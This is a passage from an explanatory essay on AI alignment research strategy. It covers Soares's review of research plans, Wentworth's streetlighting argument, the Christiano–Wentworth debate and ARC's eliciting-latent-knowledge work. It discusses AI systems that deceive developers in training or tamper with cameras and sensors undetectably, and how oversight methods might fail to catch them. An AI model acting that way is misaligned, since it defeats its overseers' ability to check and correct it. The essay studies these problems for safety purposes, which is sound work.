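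The top row uses a credence of 20% because that is roughly what Ngo gave Soares's view. With that credence and these made-up chances, work on the ordinary part is about five times as valuable as work on the weak part. To be equally valuable, work on the weak part would have to raise that part's chance from 5% to about 56%. At a credence of 90%, work on the weak part is about five times as valuable as work on the ordinary part.

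At a credence of 0.2, nearly 99% of the benefit from improving the ordinary part comes from futures in which the failure point never existed. This quantifies the reasoning behind Shah's decision to work on the futures he expects. For someone with a low *q*, that decision is sensible rather than a way of avoiding something hard.

The 0.57 threshold is only a rough guide. Ngo's figure was a credence in Soares's whole view, and the other possibilities he kept open may have failure points of their own. If the third part has only a 70% chance of working when Soares is wrong, instead of certainty, the threshold drops to about 0.48, and different chances for the other parts would change it again. A credence of 20% is well below either threshold, but a researcher who thinks a year's work would raise the weak part's chance of working much more than the ordinary part's could still reasonably choose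 the weak part.

Finding out whether the failure point is real can be worth more than either kind of work. Imagine a researcher who has a credence of 0.5 that it is real and can make one ten-point improvement. If the researcher chooses now, the best option adds 4.7 points. Learning the truth first would raise this to an average of 8.1, with 7.2 points if the failure point is real and 9 if it isn't. This version of the information argument is better because the researcher can switch to other parts of the same plan.

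### Whether the plan really needs every part

These calculations all use multiplication, which assumes that the plan is worthless without its third part. A commenter on *Focus on the Hardest Part First* doubted that this is the usual situation. The commenter imagined a problem with two manageable parts, A and B, and a third, C, that is a "scary convoluted mess". It makes sense to attack C, the commenter argued, if the whole problem can be solved in principle, most of the value can't be had without C, and it isn't easy to check that the approaches to A and B will work. The commenter thought that these conditions almost never occur together.

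The commenter's example was a start-up that matches parents with childcare. It has to market to whichever side is short of people in each area (A) and check that carers have licences and clean records (B). It also aims to show every user up-to-date availability at all times, even when they are offline (C). But C runs into a known limit on systems that store data in several places: when the connection between those places breaks, the system can't guarantee both that it will answer and that the answer is current. A founder who insisted on starting with C would be working on something impossible, when a calendar that is occasionally out of date would work well enough.

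Mayer replied that the advice was meant for cases where success requires solving every problem. A business, Mayer wrote, can earn a bit of money by partly solving each problem, but an AI built on 90% of the necessary understanding would be about 0% aligned.

The commenter had also listed three alignment problems to match: working out what a model has learned about the world, measuring how far an input lies from its training data, and solving the principal-agent problem of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests. Mayer objected that each item on the list should be necessary but not sufficient for a solution, and that the last is just alignment under another name. The commenter replied that this was the point. Much of the world economy, the commenter argued, goes into limiting the damage from agents whom nobody can fully trust, and anyone who found a general solution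 could have made trillions. The commenter expected most attempts to produce nothing of value, and even a very lucky one to yield something like an incentive scheme that limits how much harm an agent can do while appearing helpful.

Mayer's condition protects the argument, but it also makes it trivially true that every part on the list is indispensable, because the list may contain nothing else. The hard task is then to show that a real agenda has such a list. Mayer came close to conceding this in the reply that set the condition, by suggesting that researchers draw a tree and keep splitting large tasks into smaller ones until they can see how to do each. That process might leave no hardest part, and researchers would only have to decide which branch to split next.

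The commenter also made two points that survive Mayer's reply. Better versions of A and B might shore up a partial solution to C. And A, B and C may be one set of parts that is enough, without being the only one. Suppose some other part D could take C's place, with a 20% chance of working independently of C. The plan's chance is then

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times \left(1 - 0.95 \times 0.8\right) \approx 0.17,$$

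nearly five times what it was. A ten-point gain on D now adds 6.8 points and a ten-point gain on C adds 5.8, so the substitute is the better place to work, even though C is still the weakest part. A gain on the part at 0.8 adds only 2.2 points. Substitutes weaken the case for C much more than they weaken the case against spending the time on A and B.

Partial solutions are harder to judge. Mayer is right that an outcome can be all or nothing, since either some people survive the first critical try or nobody does. But half an understanding of how to direct an AI might still improve the odds, just as learning half the syllabus improves a student's odds on a pass-or-fail exam. Mayer's conclusion holds only if the odds stay near zero until the understanding is almost complete. The commenter thought this depends on whether a single self-improving AI could take over everything. If no one system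 can do that, partly effective methods might limit the damage long enough for people to improve them. In the formula with *q*, a chance of getting by without C has the same effect as a lower credence that C is a failure point.

### A hundred agendas at 1% each

Unlike a single researcher, a field can work on many problems at once. This is why Soares hopes for a hundred largely unrelated agendas aimed at the core problem, with two hundred people pursuing them. He thinks it much more likely that one of a hundred researchers with such agendas would succeed than that the core problem doesn't exist, which suggests that his own *q* is high.

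If each agenda has a 1% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

It takes 69 such agendas to reach even odds. Hopeless-looking projects can add up to a reasonable bet, then, as long as they don't all fail together. Correlation can ruin the bet without changing the chances of any single agenda:

| How the hundred agendas are related | Chance of each | Chance that at least one works |
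|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 63% |
| Even odds that none can work, otherwise 2% each | 1% | 43% |
| 90% chance that none can work, otherwise 10% each | 1% | 10% |
| All succeed or fail together | 1% | 1% |

In the 10% case, a thousand more agendas would make no noticeable difference.

In Wu's model, the difficulty of the problem affects every approach, so one approach's failure is weak evidence that the others will fail too. This creates a tension in Soares's position, because the more firmly he believes that every agenda has to get past the same core problem, the less he can treat a hundred agendas as independent. He would presumably answer that the problem is only normally hard, so there is little chance that nothing can work. The 63% figure depends on that answer, which may be right.

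Researchers who share assumptions and methods are also more likely to make the same errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes ten papers that each offer evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. If they all rest on the same conceptual framework, one flaw in it could undermine all ten, and anyone who counts them as independent evidence will be far too confident. Dung and Mai found that the three cheapest techniques they examined, including training on people's ratings, share almost all their failure modes. They recommend that research often favour a less reliable technique that fails in different conditions from existing ones over a more reliable technique that fails in the same conditions. If an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding one that always fails along with it leaves the risk at 10%, while adding an independent one that fails half the time cuts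 the risk to 5%.

In practice, the field has fewer than a hundred agendas for any one problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links 29 agendas to the problem of goals that generalise badly outside training, 6 to the difficulty of making an AI corrigible, and none to the worry that any plan good enough to prevent catastrophe would be too complex for people to understand. These counts rest on the reviewers' best guesses about which problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded, and affecting a problem is much less than solving it. Even if success by any of the 29 would solve the generalisation problem, and each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 25%.

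Some funders now deliberately fund varied research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justifies a $7.5 million grant partly by the need for "uncorrelated work" in case today's dominant methods don't scale. The money went to the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million created by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute picked the first 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. This variety should make the projects less likely to all share one mistaken assumption. But the institute judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and a project could do well on all of these without being one that would solve the core problem if it worked.

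## Whether current research misses the failure point

Soares wants more people on the core problem because he thinks hardly anyone is working on it. If he is wrong about that, a new researcher could accept everything else he says and still do more good elsewhere. Most of the case that he is right comes from two posts. In July 2022 Soares went through other researchers' plans one by one, and in December 2024 Wentworth tried to explain why people in the field keep ending up working on easier problems.

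### Soares's verdicts and the replies

Soares puts roughly the same question to every plan: what would keep the AI on course once its abilities generalise far beyond its training?

He argues that truthful AI would help only if truthfulness had some special feature that let it survive the sharp left turn when other good properties don't, and he sees no sign of one. Nobody knows how to build an AI that would keep making diamond after the turn, and he thinks truth is a harder target than diamond. To define truthfulness, developers would have to specify what the operators believe, which translations of the AI's concepts would mislead them, and what the AI may honestly leave out. An AI that kept telling the truth would still have to accept correction.

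Cotton-Barratt replied that the work had other purposes. Norms of truthfulness for AI might help society deal with hard problems, including alignment, and the topic might attract talented people who would otherwise not work on anything related. He described using a truthful AI to help solve alignment as more of a "hypothetical sideshow" than a real plan. The main contributor to the paper's appendix on alignment agreed, and pointed to its prediction that truthfulness research would run into many of the same difficulties as alignment. Soares was therefore right that the work doesn't attack the core of the alignment problem, but he was judging it as a plan for solving alignment, and it was never offered as one.

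In ELK, developers train a second system, the reporter, to report what the main AI knows. In the version Soares describes, the reporter raises the alarm when the AI starts to contemplate deception. A third system then provokes the bad behaviour so that gradient descent can remove it.

Soares sees two ways for this to go wrong. The AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, much as people's technical knowledge built up in their culture rather than their genes, and then there may be no quick way to train the fault out. The reporter might also lose track of the AI's concepts. He imagines scientists who scan the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and learn to tell what an animal sees. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists can no longer interpret the scans. If the reporter does keep up, it has presumably gone through a sharp left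 turn of its own, and developers need some way to keep it honest. He concludes that the plan mostly assumes away the hard problem.

He had last tried to understand ELK while Christiano was on holiday, so he wrote this dialogue with an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt. The people working on ELK objected to his description. One of them wrote that ARC doesn't expect to be able to ask an AI whether it is being deceptive, since the AI might not know. ARC wants answers to a narrower set of questions, enough to judge how good the consequences of an action would be. This researcher also said that ELK wasn't meant to deal with the sharp left turn. It addresses a danger that would exist even if abilities grew smoothly, because the tasks that developers can currently use to make an AI powerful also reward it for taking power from people.

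Christiano thought the turn did matter for ELK, since a reporter might be accurate on questions people can check and fail on the ones they can't. But he denied that ARC had overlooked abilities that arise outside ordinary training. He listed four sources of them:

- The AI may run a search of its own, for example for policies that work well.
- Patterns of thought may spread inside the AI because they gain influence there, as in natural selection.
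- The AI may reason about how to think better.
- The AI may put entirely new algorithms to use.

Christiano thought some of these were real problems, but that none was fatal to the approach. He argued, for example, that an AI aligned up to that point would want to stay aligned, so it would treat a risky new way of thinking as a problem to solve. His reasons may be wrong, and he found the sharp left turn too vaguely described to test ELK against properly. But he gave reasons to expect ELK to cope, so he wasn't simply assuming the problem away.

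Soares argues that Drexler's narrow AI services will either lack whatever makes intelligence so powerful, and so be unable to do what is needed, or include one with enough of it to bring back the whole alignment problem. He also expects that somebody's undivided system would end the world before people with narrow services could save it. A commenter complained that people around MIRI had long been attacking a straw man of Drexler's ideas, and argued that modular systems are everywhere and are easier to supervise. For example, three plotters would be much easier to catch if they could communicate only on Slack and someone else could read the messages. The commenter thought that dividing an AI would let people work on the hard problems separately, though it wouldn't make them disappear. To deal with rivals who build undivided systems, the commenter proposed global coordination, which they said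 every winning strategy would need at some point anyway.

Soares is friendlier to interpretability, but he thinks it would solve the hard problem only if it succeeded wildly. The tools would have to keep working for difficult concepts after the turn. The AI's design would have to make it unusually easy to aim, and the tools would have to let people understand it deeply enough to aim it. He is sceptical about all of this, and thinks most people in the field are pursuing easier goals.

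When a reader asked what a more ambitious programme would look like, Wentworth gave three requirements. The tools must keep working when an AI's architecture and concepts change. They must connect structures inside the network to things people can recognise, such as a search process or an object in the world. They must guarantee that no dangerous thinking takes place outside the structures they can read. Wentworth added that understanding a hundred parts separately doesn't mean understanding the system they form. If it did, we would already understand neural networks, because each artificial neuron is very simple.

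Wentworth's work on natural abstractions is one of the few proposals that Soares counts as an attack on the problem. But Soares has an imaginary Wentworth say that he spends most of his time on a descriptive account of human values instead. The real Wentworth replied that this had merely come up once in a conversation with Yudkowsky, and that he was mostly studying how minds and AI systems represent abstractions and how those match structures in the world. The correction affects Soares's overall verdict, because he had written that nobody was spending much time on natural abstractions.

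The discussion of Armstrong and Gorman's work on concept extrapolation is the only one made up of real quotations, which they had asked for. Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares write the post, doubts that making an image classifier cautious has much in common with making an AGI safe. He compares the two to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator, and worries that using the word "alignment" for both creates a false sense of progress. Armstrong replied that having the AI ask about unclear cases was a minor part of the method. The main aim was for the AI to generate several ways of extending its goals to new situations, at least one of which people could survive, and for some further process to select a good one. He had found almost no usable research on this by anyone else, which resembles Soares's own complaint about the field.

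### The overall verdict and how far to trust it

Soares sorts the approaches he discussed into four groups:

| Soares's judgement in 2022 | Approaches |
|---|---|
| Tries to solve part of the hard problem, though too slowly to help much | About three lines of research that MIRI supported |
| Might help with the core if it succeeded far beyond his expectations | Natural abstractions, and perhaps very ambitious interpretability |
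| Mostly doesn't help with the core, but might make AI a little safer if other work solved it | Concept extrapolation and current interpretability |
| Assumes the problem away or hopes to avoid it | At least nine, including truthful AI, ELK, AI services, political agreements between AI developers and breeding cleverer people |

He was slightly surprised at how many approaches had some bearing on the hard problem, but not much encouraged, because researchers weren't spread evenly over them. He estimated that three to six people were doing the kind of work in the top row and would need a century at the previous decade's pace. With fifty people, he thought, one of them might find a lead that solved the whole problem in time. He had tried for a few years himself without success.

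The weakness of the review is that Soares usually argues with imagined versions of the researchers. He admits this, and says he has probably rounded some proposals to "stupider versions of themselves". He had shown a few of the dialogues to the people concerned but found that this delayed publication too much. When LessWrong users later looked back at the posts of 2022, one reviewer said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases. The reviewer argued that without quotations, readers have no reason to believe a critic is attacking more than a stereotype. Another user answered that checking every section would have been too much work in a review of so many people, that Soares had been open about what he was doing, and that readers could correct him in the comments.

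The researchers corrected Soares, who had got several details of their plans wrong. But Cotton-Barratt and Shah confirmed that their work wasn't aimed at the sharp left turn, as did the truthfulness appendix's author and one of the ELK researchers. Soares's claim that most plans don't address his problem is therefore better supported than his descriptions of the plans.

Soares's claim that this is a mistake is less secure, because it depends on how likely the turn is. Shah took Soares to be assuming that advanced abilities have roughly one natural structure, which nearly any AGI would end up with. Shah's own plan is to strengthen people's oversight of both an AI's reasoning and its actions during training. He accepted that this would do little to help if Soares is right about that. But if several structures are possible and the deadly one is only the default, he thought better oversight might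 lead training to a safer one, and so help with the turn.

Even so, some of the people Soares criticised also wanted more work on the central problems. Cotton-Barratt strongly agreed that the field would be healthier with more people aiming at them. Ngo had recently written a similar post, listing research directions and explaining why he didn't expect them to be enough if alignment turned out to be hard. He wanted more people to prepare for that possibility, while keeping some hope for ideas nobody had yet thought of.

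Shah later pointed to a different bottleneck, telling Wiblin in December 2025 that deciding what safety work to do was a smaller challenge than getting it done amid the competing demands of an AI company. If he is right, the problem that most needs attention may not be a research problem.

The review was also incomplete. One commenter had designed an agent and proved that, with one parameter set high enough, it wouldn't try to kill everyone and would still eventually match human intelligence. The proof relies on an idealised assumption, and the design is far too demanding to run. The commenter considered these ordinary computer-science problems and was astonished that almost nobody discussed the work. MIRI, where Soares worked, had also funded or offered to fund most of the researchers he rated highly. He acknowledges this and explains that MIRI looks for people whose success would help with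 the hard problem, but his ranking and MIRI's funding decisions still reflect the same view of which research is useful.

### How a field could drift towards easy problems

A favourable reviewer of Soares's post thought the field had made very little progress despite a large influx of talent and money, and worried that its experts' pay and standing depended on believing that their work was good and tractable. Wentworth's December 2024 post develops this sort of suspicion in more detail.

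In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth takes it as given that most alignment researchers are streetlighting, and refers anyone who disagrees to a series of his own posts and to Soares's review. His post explains how researchers could come to neglect the core without intending to, but it adds no independent evidence that they do neglect it.

He imagines two researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and have a few months' funding. Alice works on ELK, and Bob works on having AIs debate in front of a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands much better why ELK is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has some small results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that he has produced results, though nobody can easily measure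 how much they help humanity survive.

If people leave hard problems sooner than easy ones, most of the field could end up working on easy problems. Suppose half of all newcomers start on hard problems and leave after six months on average, while the other half start on easy ones and stay for five years. Once the numbers settle, there will be ten people on easy problems for each person on a hard one. These figures are invented, but when newcomers split equally, the ratio depends only on how long people stay.

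Wentworth thinks selection also works on ideas inside AI companies. He imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults Eliezer, who says that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, and Paul, whose views could just about be read as allowing racing. Sam adopts Paul's view as the company's official position, and the version that eventually spreads through the company is friendlier to racing than anything Paul believes.

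Selection doesn't explain why so many newcomers choose easy problems in the first place, so Wentworth adds a third researcher, Carol. While studying ELK, she notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In the worst case nobody could detect the tampering, so developers would have nothing to train against and no way to tell whether a fix had worked. Carol briefly wonders whether she could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the core of ELK. Within seconds she realizes she has no idea where to start, and her attention drifts back to something easier.

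On this account, Carol turns away from the full problem first and finds her reasons afterwards. She may say that it is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that work on the easier version still makes useful progress, or that her work will help with near-term AIs, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers the question, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

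He proposes recruiting people who can see how to start on the hard problems. He says that most newcomers arrive through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that typical science and engineering undergraduates don't have the background for these problems. He thinks recruits should be at roughly the level of a postdoctoral researcher in physics, with or without the degree. He would also like them to form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

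Alice's and Carol's stories complicate the claim that the field neglects the hard problem. Soares classed ELK among the plans that assume the hard problem away or avoid it, but Wentworth uses it as his example of a hard problem that people abandon. They agree that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, but disagree about whether ELK, one of its best-known problems, is one of them.

### What the critics say

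Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on, even if researchers choose them for the reasons he describes, and his critics take up this point.

LessWrong users review each year's posts in retrospect, and 94 people wrote reviews of posts from 2024, according to *Voting results for the 2024 review*. One of them gave *The Field of AI Alignment* a score of −4. The reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems, and that about 80% of the post is a complaint that other researchers don't share his preference for physics-style theory. The reviewer accepted that streetlighting is sometimes a problem and that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

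Another commenter described the opposite error, perseveration, which means sticking with an irrelevant problem or a doomed method. Theorists disagree about what the core of alignment is, so most of them must be wrong, and the commenter guessed that perseveration had historically done as much damage as streetlighting. On this view, Alice was right to stop. But a different critic thought she might have given up too soon. This critic wrote that strong theoretical arguments can sometimes rule out a whole class of solutions, but that nobody has such an argument against ELK or debate, and that people often mistake the first apparent hurdle for proof that a method can't work.

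The AI researcher Leo Gao argued that weak work is common in every field, so its presence in alignment isn't evidence that the field has gone astray. He compared alignment with attempts to make AI more capable. Some experts on language used to insist that neural networks had picked up only the surface of language and that improving them was no progress towards real understanding, but those networks turned out to be a large part of the answer. Wentworth replied that he was less worried about the amount of bad work than about its popularity. Gao answered that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and a paper showing how predictably language models improve with size went almost unnoticed when it appeared.

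Their exchange ended in partial agreement. Wentworth said that interpretability was much closer in culture and outlook to the kind of field he would like to see, although he thought 90% of the work in it was poor, usually because of streetlighting. He thought interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as long as it seems to have. The dispute is therefore partly about how much time is left. tsvibt, another harsh critic, also believed that the field as it was in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working on whatever was easiest, but that this would take far too long.

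Many readers disliked Wentworth's psychological account of researchers. One reviewer for the 2024 retrospective called speculation about opponents' mental failings their least favourite kind of LessWrong post. Wentworth had expected this objection and apologised for the unfairness of talking about colleagues as if they were children. But the account of Carol has a deeper flaw. Wentworth says that if someone argues her out of one rationalisation, she will promptly find another. If any defence can count as a rationalisation, researchers cannot show that they chose their problem for good reasons. The only fair test is to examine the work and the arguments for it, which Wentworth asked people to discuss elsewhere.

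Commenters also disagreed about whether Carol's flinch happens. One doubted it, because people in the field win approval for pointing out new difficulties. Another had seen it often, and recalled that five years earlier researchers would openly say the real problems were too hard and they needed to eat. A third, who had met 100 to 200 AI safety people in about two years, said the vast majority worked on comfortable problems with visible results. This commenter thought much of that was natural, since beginners have little to contribute at first and some improve.

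A more favourable reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but objected to Wentworth's picture of research as working backwards from a problem that people have to solve. The reviewer thought that researchers with well-developed taste could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and that the field should aim at deep scientific understanding. By that standard, a project's distance from the failure point is a poor measure of its worth.

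Wentworth's claims about recruits are easier to check, and they held up least well. A commenter cited figures from MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, showing that only about 20% of its participants in the previous four rounds had been undergraduates. About half of those accepted were working professionals. Personal recommendations and posts on X brought in the most applicants, while student groups ranked sixth. These figures cover one programme, but it is one of the main ways into the field.

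One commenter questioned whether physics is the right preparation. The commenter thought that the hard parts of alignment call for an unusual willingness to stay confused, and gave the example of Einstein, who spent about ten years working towards one of his theories. Wentworth replied that he had physicists in mind mainly for their large stock of mathematical tools, since people usually start making progress on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know how to handle.

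The discussion did give some support to the story of Alice and Bob. When a physics student asked how to start in alignment, one commenter warned that MATS would push them towards easy, fundable projects. A defender of MATS rejected most of this criticism but conceded that participants shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early in their careers, and wanted to let some of them explore for a year or two without a six-month deadline. Another researcher said they had recently stopped chasing one paper after another, were much happier, and would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. This evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns funding, which people can observe more easily than a flinch.

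### Counting the field's effort

Soares and Wentworth both rely on their impressions of who is working on what. The available counts are rough, and several are old. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* repeats an estimate, made within about a year of Soares's review, of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers. If three to six people were then doing the foundational work he rated highest, they made up 1% to 2% of the field. The fifty he wished for would have been about a sixth, a much smaller shift than his rhetoric suggests.

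Volunteers have compiled yearly lists of research agendas, but counting the agendas can mislead because an entry may represent a large laboratory or one person. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 edition, therefore suggests judging size by estimates of funding and full-time staff instead. It also notes a turn from alignment towards control, which means arranging safeguards so that an AI can't do serious harm even if it tries to.

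By the next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, people were also moving from technical research into governance. MIRI had become a policy organisation. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had moved governance research to the top of its recommendations, where technical safety had been for four years. These changes probably made the core problem more neglected, since MIRI had backed most of the researchers in Soares's top group. Growth elsewhere may have partly offset this. The reviewer who gave Wentworth's post −4 observed that the field was still growing every year, with many of the new projects on agent foundations.

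The 2025 edition linked 29 agendas to the problem of goals that generalise badly, which is close to the centre of the sharp left turn. This seems to count against the claim of neglect, but an agenda can be relevant to a problem without being able to solve it, and Soares would probably put many of the 29 in the lower half of his table.

The results of a better census would still depend on what the person counting chose to include. Two commenters on Wentworth's post gave conflicting estimates, neither of them from a survey. One suggested that more than 90% of alignment funding goes to people who don't seriously claim that their research would plausibly help to prevent catastrophe, and marked the figure as needing a citation. The other replied that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew did claim this, and that about 90% of them were doing work that looked good for that purpose. The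 second commenter mostly knew people at or near ARC, the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, and acknowledged that researchers elsewhere might be worse.

Head counts also leave out the people who tried the core problem and gave up. If few people work on a problem because nobody noticed it, the next recruit may well find something useful. But if few people work on it because most who try it leave, as Alice did, the next recruit will probably leave too. Soares's own years of failed attempts suggest that such departures explain at least part of the gap. Wentworth would answer that the wrong people have been trying. The best evidence for his view would be a group of recruits with the background he recommends who stay on the core problem and make progress.

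## Whether a failure point can be worked on before it appears

The recruits Wentworth wants could make progress only if people can study the core problem before it appears in any AI. Soares thinks people will have to, because once AGIs exist, he expects humanity to kill itself by accident within a few years unless someone ends the danger first. People therefore probably have to master general intelligence before they have spent much time working with it. He says this makes the problem trickier but wouldn't destroy his hope by itself.

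Christiano and Wentworth argued about how to do such work in the comments under Soares's July 2022 post.

### Whether stating the problem is the hard part

Christiano would try to solve the hardest difficulties that people can already describe concretely. He accepts that this leaves out dangers nobody has foreseen and that no single solution would be enough, but he expects the lessons to carry over. He also advises against giving up on an approach before seeing fairly precisely where it gets stuck, because he hopes to make most of his progress by studying those sticking points closely.

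Wentworth replied, in a summary he called uncharitable, that Christiano was assuming that finding a faithful, concrete statement of the problem isn't itself the hard part. If it is, he argued, people who work only on what they can already state will fail automatically. Their work might clarify the rest a little, but Wentworth expected that to be far too slow. When similar obstacles turn up in many strategies, he would treat the resemblance as evidence, look for one description that covers them all, and mostly ignore strategies that don't address those obstacles. He thought Christiano was making the same mistake as someone who says we have no idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until the last large trial is over.

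Christiano thought Wentworth had misunderstood "concrete" to mean mathematical. A difficulty is concrete if people can give examples of it, say which step of a particular plan it breaks, and would change their minds if that step turned out to be fine. An AI that behaves well in training to deceive its developers meets this standard, as does a mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours.

Christiano didn't see the sharp left turn as the kind of pattern Wentworth described. He would have accepted the idea if researchers had gone through many plausible plans, found that they all failed for one underlying reason, and named that reason. But he thought existing plans fail in more basic ways that people can spell out, and he knew of no plan that survived those and then failed because of a sharp left turn. To work on the turn, he wanted to know what the AI would be computing, why that computation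 would stay accurate in unfamiliar situations, and why a reporter trained on it would not.

This seems a little harsh on Soares, whose OpenMind story identifies a safeguard that fails (the shutdown training) and explains why. But the story contains nothing about the computation inside the system, which somebody designing a reporter needs to know about.

Christiano then considered two things Wentworth might mean. The first was that the concrete difficulties are symptoms of something deeper. Christiano would still study the symptoms in that case, as a confused physicist would study the simplest phenomenon that makes no sense. The second was that a separate difficulty arises later in the plan, and nobody can describe it concretely. He admitted that a good argument for such a difficulty would be a problem for his method, and said he was looking for one but hadn't found it.

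Wentworth also objected that the method ignores unknown dangers, and that good security engineers do the opposite. Christiano replied that people who are good at security spend most of their time on particular attacks. In his caricature of the objection, a cryptographer notices that an attacker can secretly change messages between two people and proposes a better way to distribute keys, and a sceptic replies that the real difficulty is that security is hard.

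A third participant worried that someone following Wentworth's approach could spend forever trying to state a problem that doesn't exist. Wentworth said they would have two chances to notice, first when they looked for a pattern in the failures and again when they tried to make the pattern precise. He claimed that his approach was better than Christiano's because it used strictly more evidence. That is true only if a researcher's sense of a pattern is reliable enough to be worth using, which Wentworth and Christiano disagreed about in the case of the sharp left turn.

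### The vault and the camera

ARC had already published a long example of Christiano's method, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show for a possible sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video people would like.

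Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks equally good either way. But the predictor must represent the tampering somehow to predict the video correctly, and an ELK reporter has to extract that knowledge.

Christiano and colleagues approach this as a game between a Builder and a Breaker:

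1. The Builder proposes a way to train a reporter.
2. The Breaker describes a possible world in which the method might fail.
3. The Builder says what a good reporter would do in that world.
4. The Breaker describes a bad reporter that the training might produce instead.
5. The Builder can argue that the Breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the Breaker wins, the Builder has to propose something else. If the Builder wins, the Breaker looks for another case.

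The Builder's first idea is to train the reporter on easy questions. In the training scenes, a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people can label everything correctly. The Builder hopes that a reporter trained this way will also be honest about scenes people can't understand.

The Breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. Let *z* stand for everything the predictor has worked out about a scene, *a* for the actions, and $\hat v$ for the predicted video. Two different reporters could come out of the training:

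$$\text{direct translator: } T(z) \qquad\qquad \text{human simulator: } H(a, \hat v)$$

The direct translator converts the information in the predictor into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video. People judge easy scenes correctly, so on those the two give identical answers and have the same loss. If people mislabel a few scenes, the human simulator has a lower loss because it copies their mistakes. Once the vault's AI can tamper undetectably, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it's still there.

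This is the same ambiguity as between goals A and B at OpenMind, but with enough detail that someone can propose a fix and check it. The Builder tries three more:

| The Builder's proposal | The Breaker's answer |
|---|---|
| People operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the scenes themselves | The reporter simulates the best reasoning a person could do, and misses tricks based on physics that people don't know |
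| AI assistants first teach people as much new science as possible | Gradient descent may discover things much more cheaply than science does, so the vault's AI still knows things that people can't afford to learn |
| A search finds the best model of the world that people could adopt, and they label scenes with that | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people can't use it to answer the question |

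An example shows why the first proposal in the table fails. Suppose a person could find a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that all is well. The operator's labels therefore penalise a reporter that simulates the observer, but not one that simulates a very patient person who checks for all hundred. That second reporter still misses any flaw that nobody could have thought of.

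The Breaker's cases can be unlikely as long as they are possible, but the failure has to be clear-cut. The model must understand the question and give a plainly wrong answer that it knows is wrong. Christiano and colleagues plan for the worst case because a method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, before anyone could replace it. They also suspect that worst-case methods may be easier to find than methods that merely work in practice, since researchers can test them quickly on simple imaginary cases. A commenter under *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* makes the same point with arithmetic. Someone adding the numbers from 1 to 99 can add them one at a time, or notice that they form 49 pairs that each add up to 100, with 50 left over. The second method gives 4,950 and works for any such list.

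People could work on this failure point long before any AI could fool them in this way. They found a specific failure, ruled out several fixes, and ended up with a clearer problem than they started with: ontology identification, which Yudkowsky had raised in 2015 with his diamond maximiser. This gives some support to both sides of the 2022 exchange. Christiano can point out that concrete cases led to a general obstacle, and Wentworth that others had noticed it first. Christiano and his colleagues say that many researchers had described similar problems over the previous ten years, and that their own contribution was mainly to state the problem more precisely.

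The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. It also ran a prize for new proposals. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, one strategy that earned an honourable mention uses pairs of imagined worlds with identical video. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, someone has hacked the camera and stolen it. A human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would, has to answer the same way in both, so the proposal penalises it by rewarding reporters whose answers depend on what actually happened. However, a reporter's answers could presumably depend on the hidden facts without describing them truthfully.

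### What ARC is doing now

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hasn't solved eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and it has moved to the more basic question of how to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher there, describes the hoped-for result. Developers would watch a network during training and record each new structure as it forms. They would use these records to estimate how often the finished model would do something catastrophic, even if they had never seen it do so, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

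ARC wants these estimates to be "mechanistic". It has no full definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that behaviour nobody has observed resembles behaviour that somebody has. The same researcher illustrates this with the numbers below $2^{30}$, about a billion. Give each number a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and try to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even and 480 odd, for a total of 40. The two kinds of estimate are then

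$$\text{sampling: } \frac{40}{1000} = 0.04 \qquad\qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{40}{2^{30}} \approx 0.00000004$$

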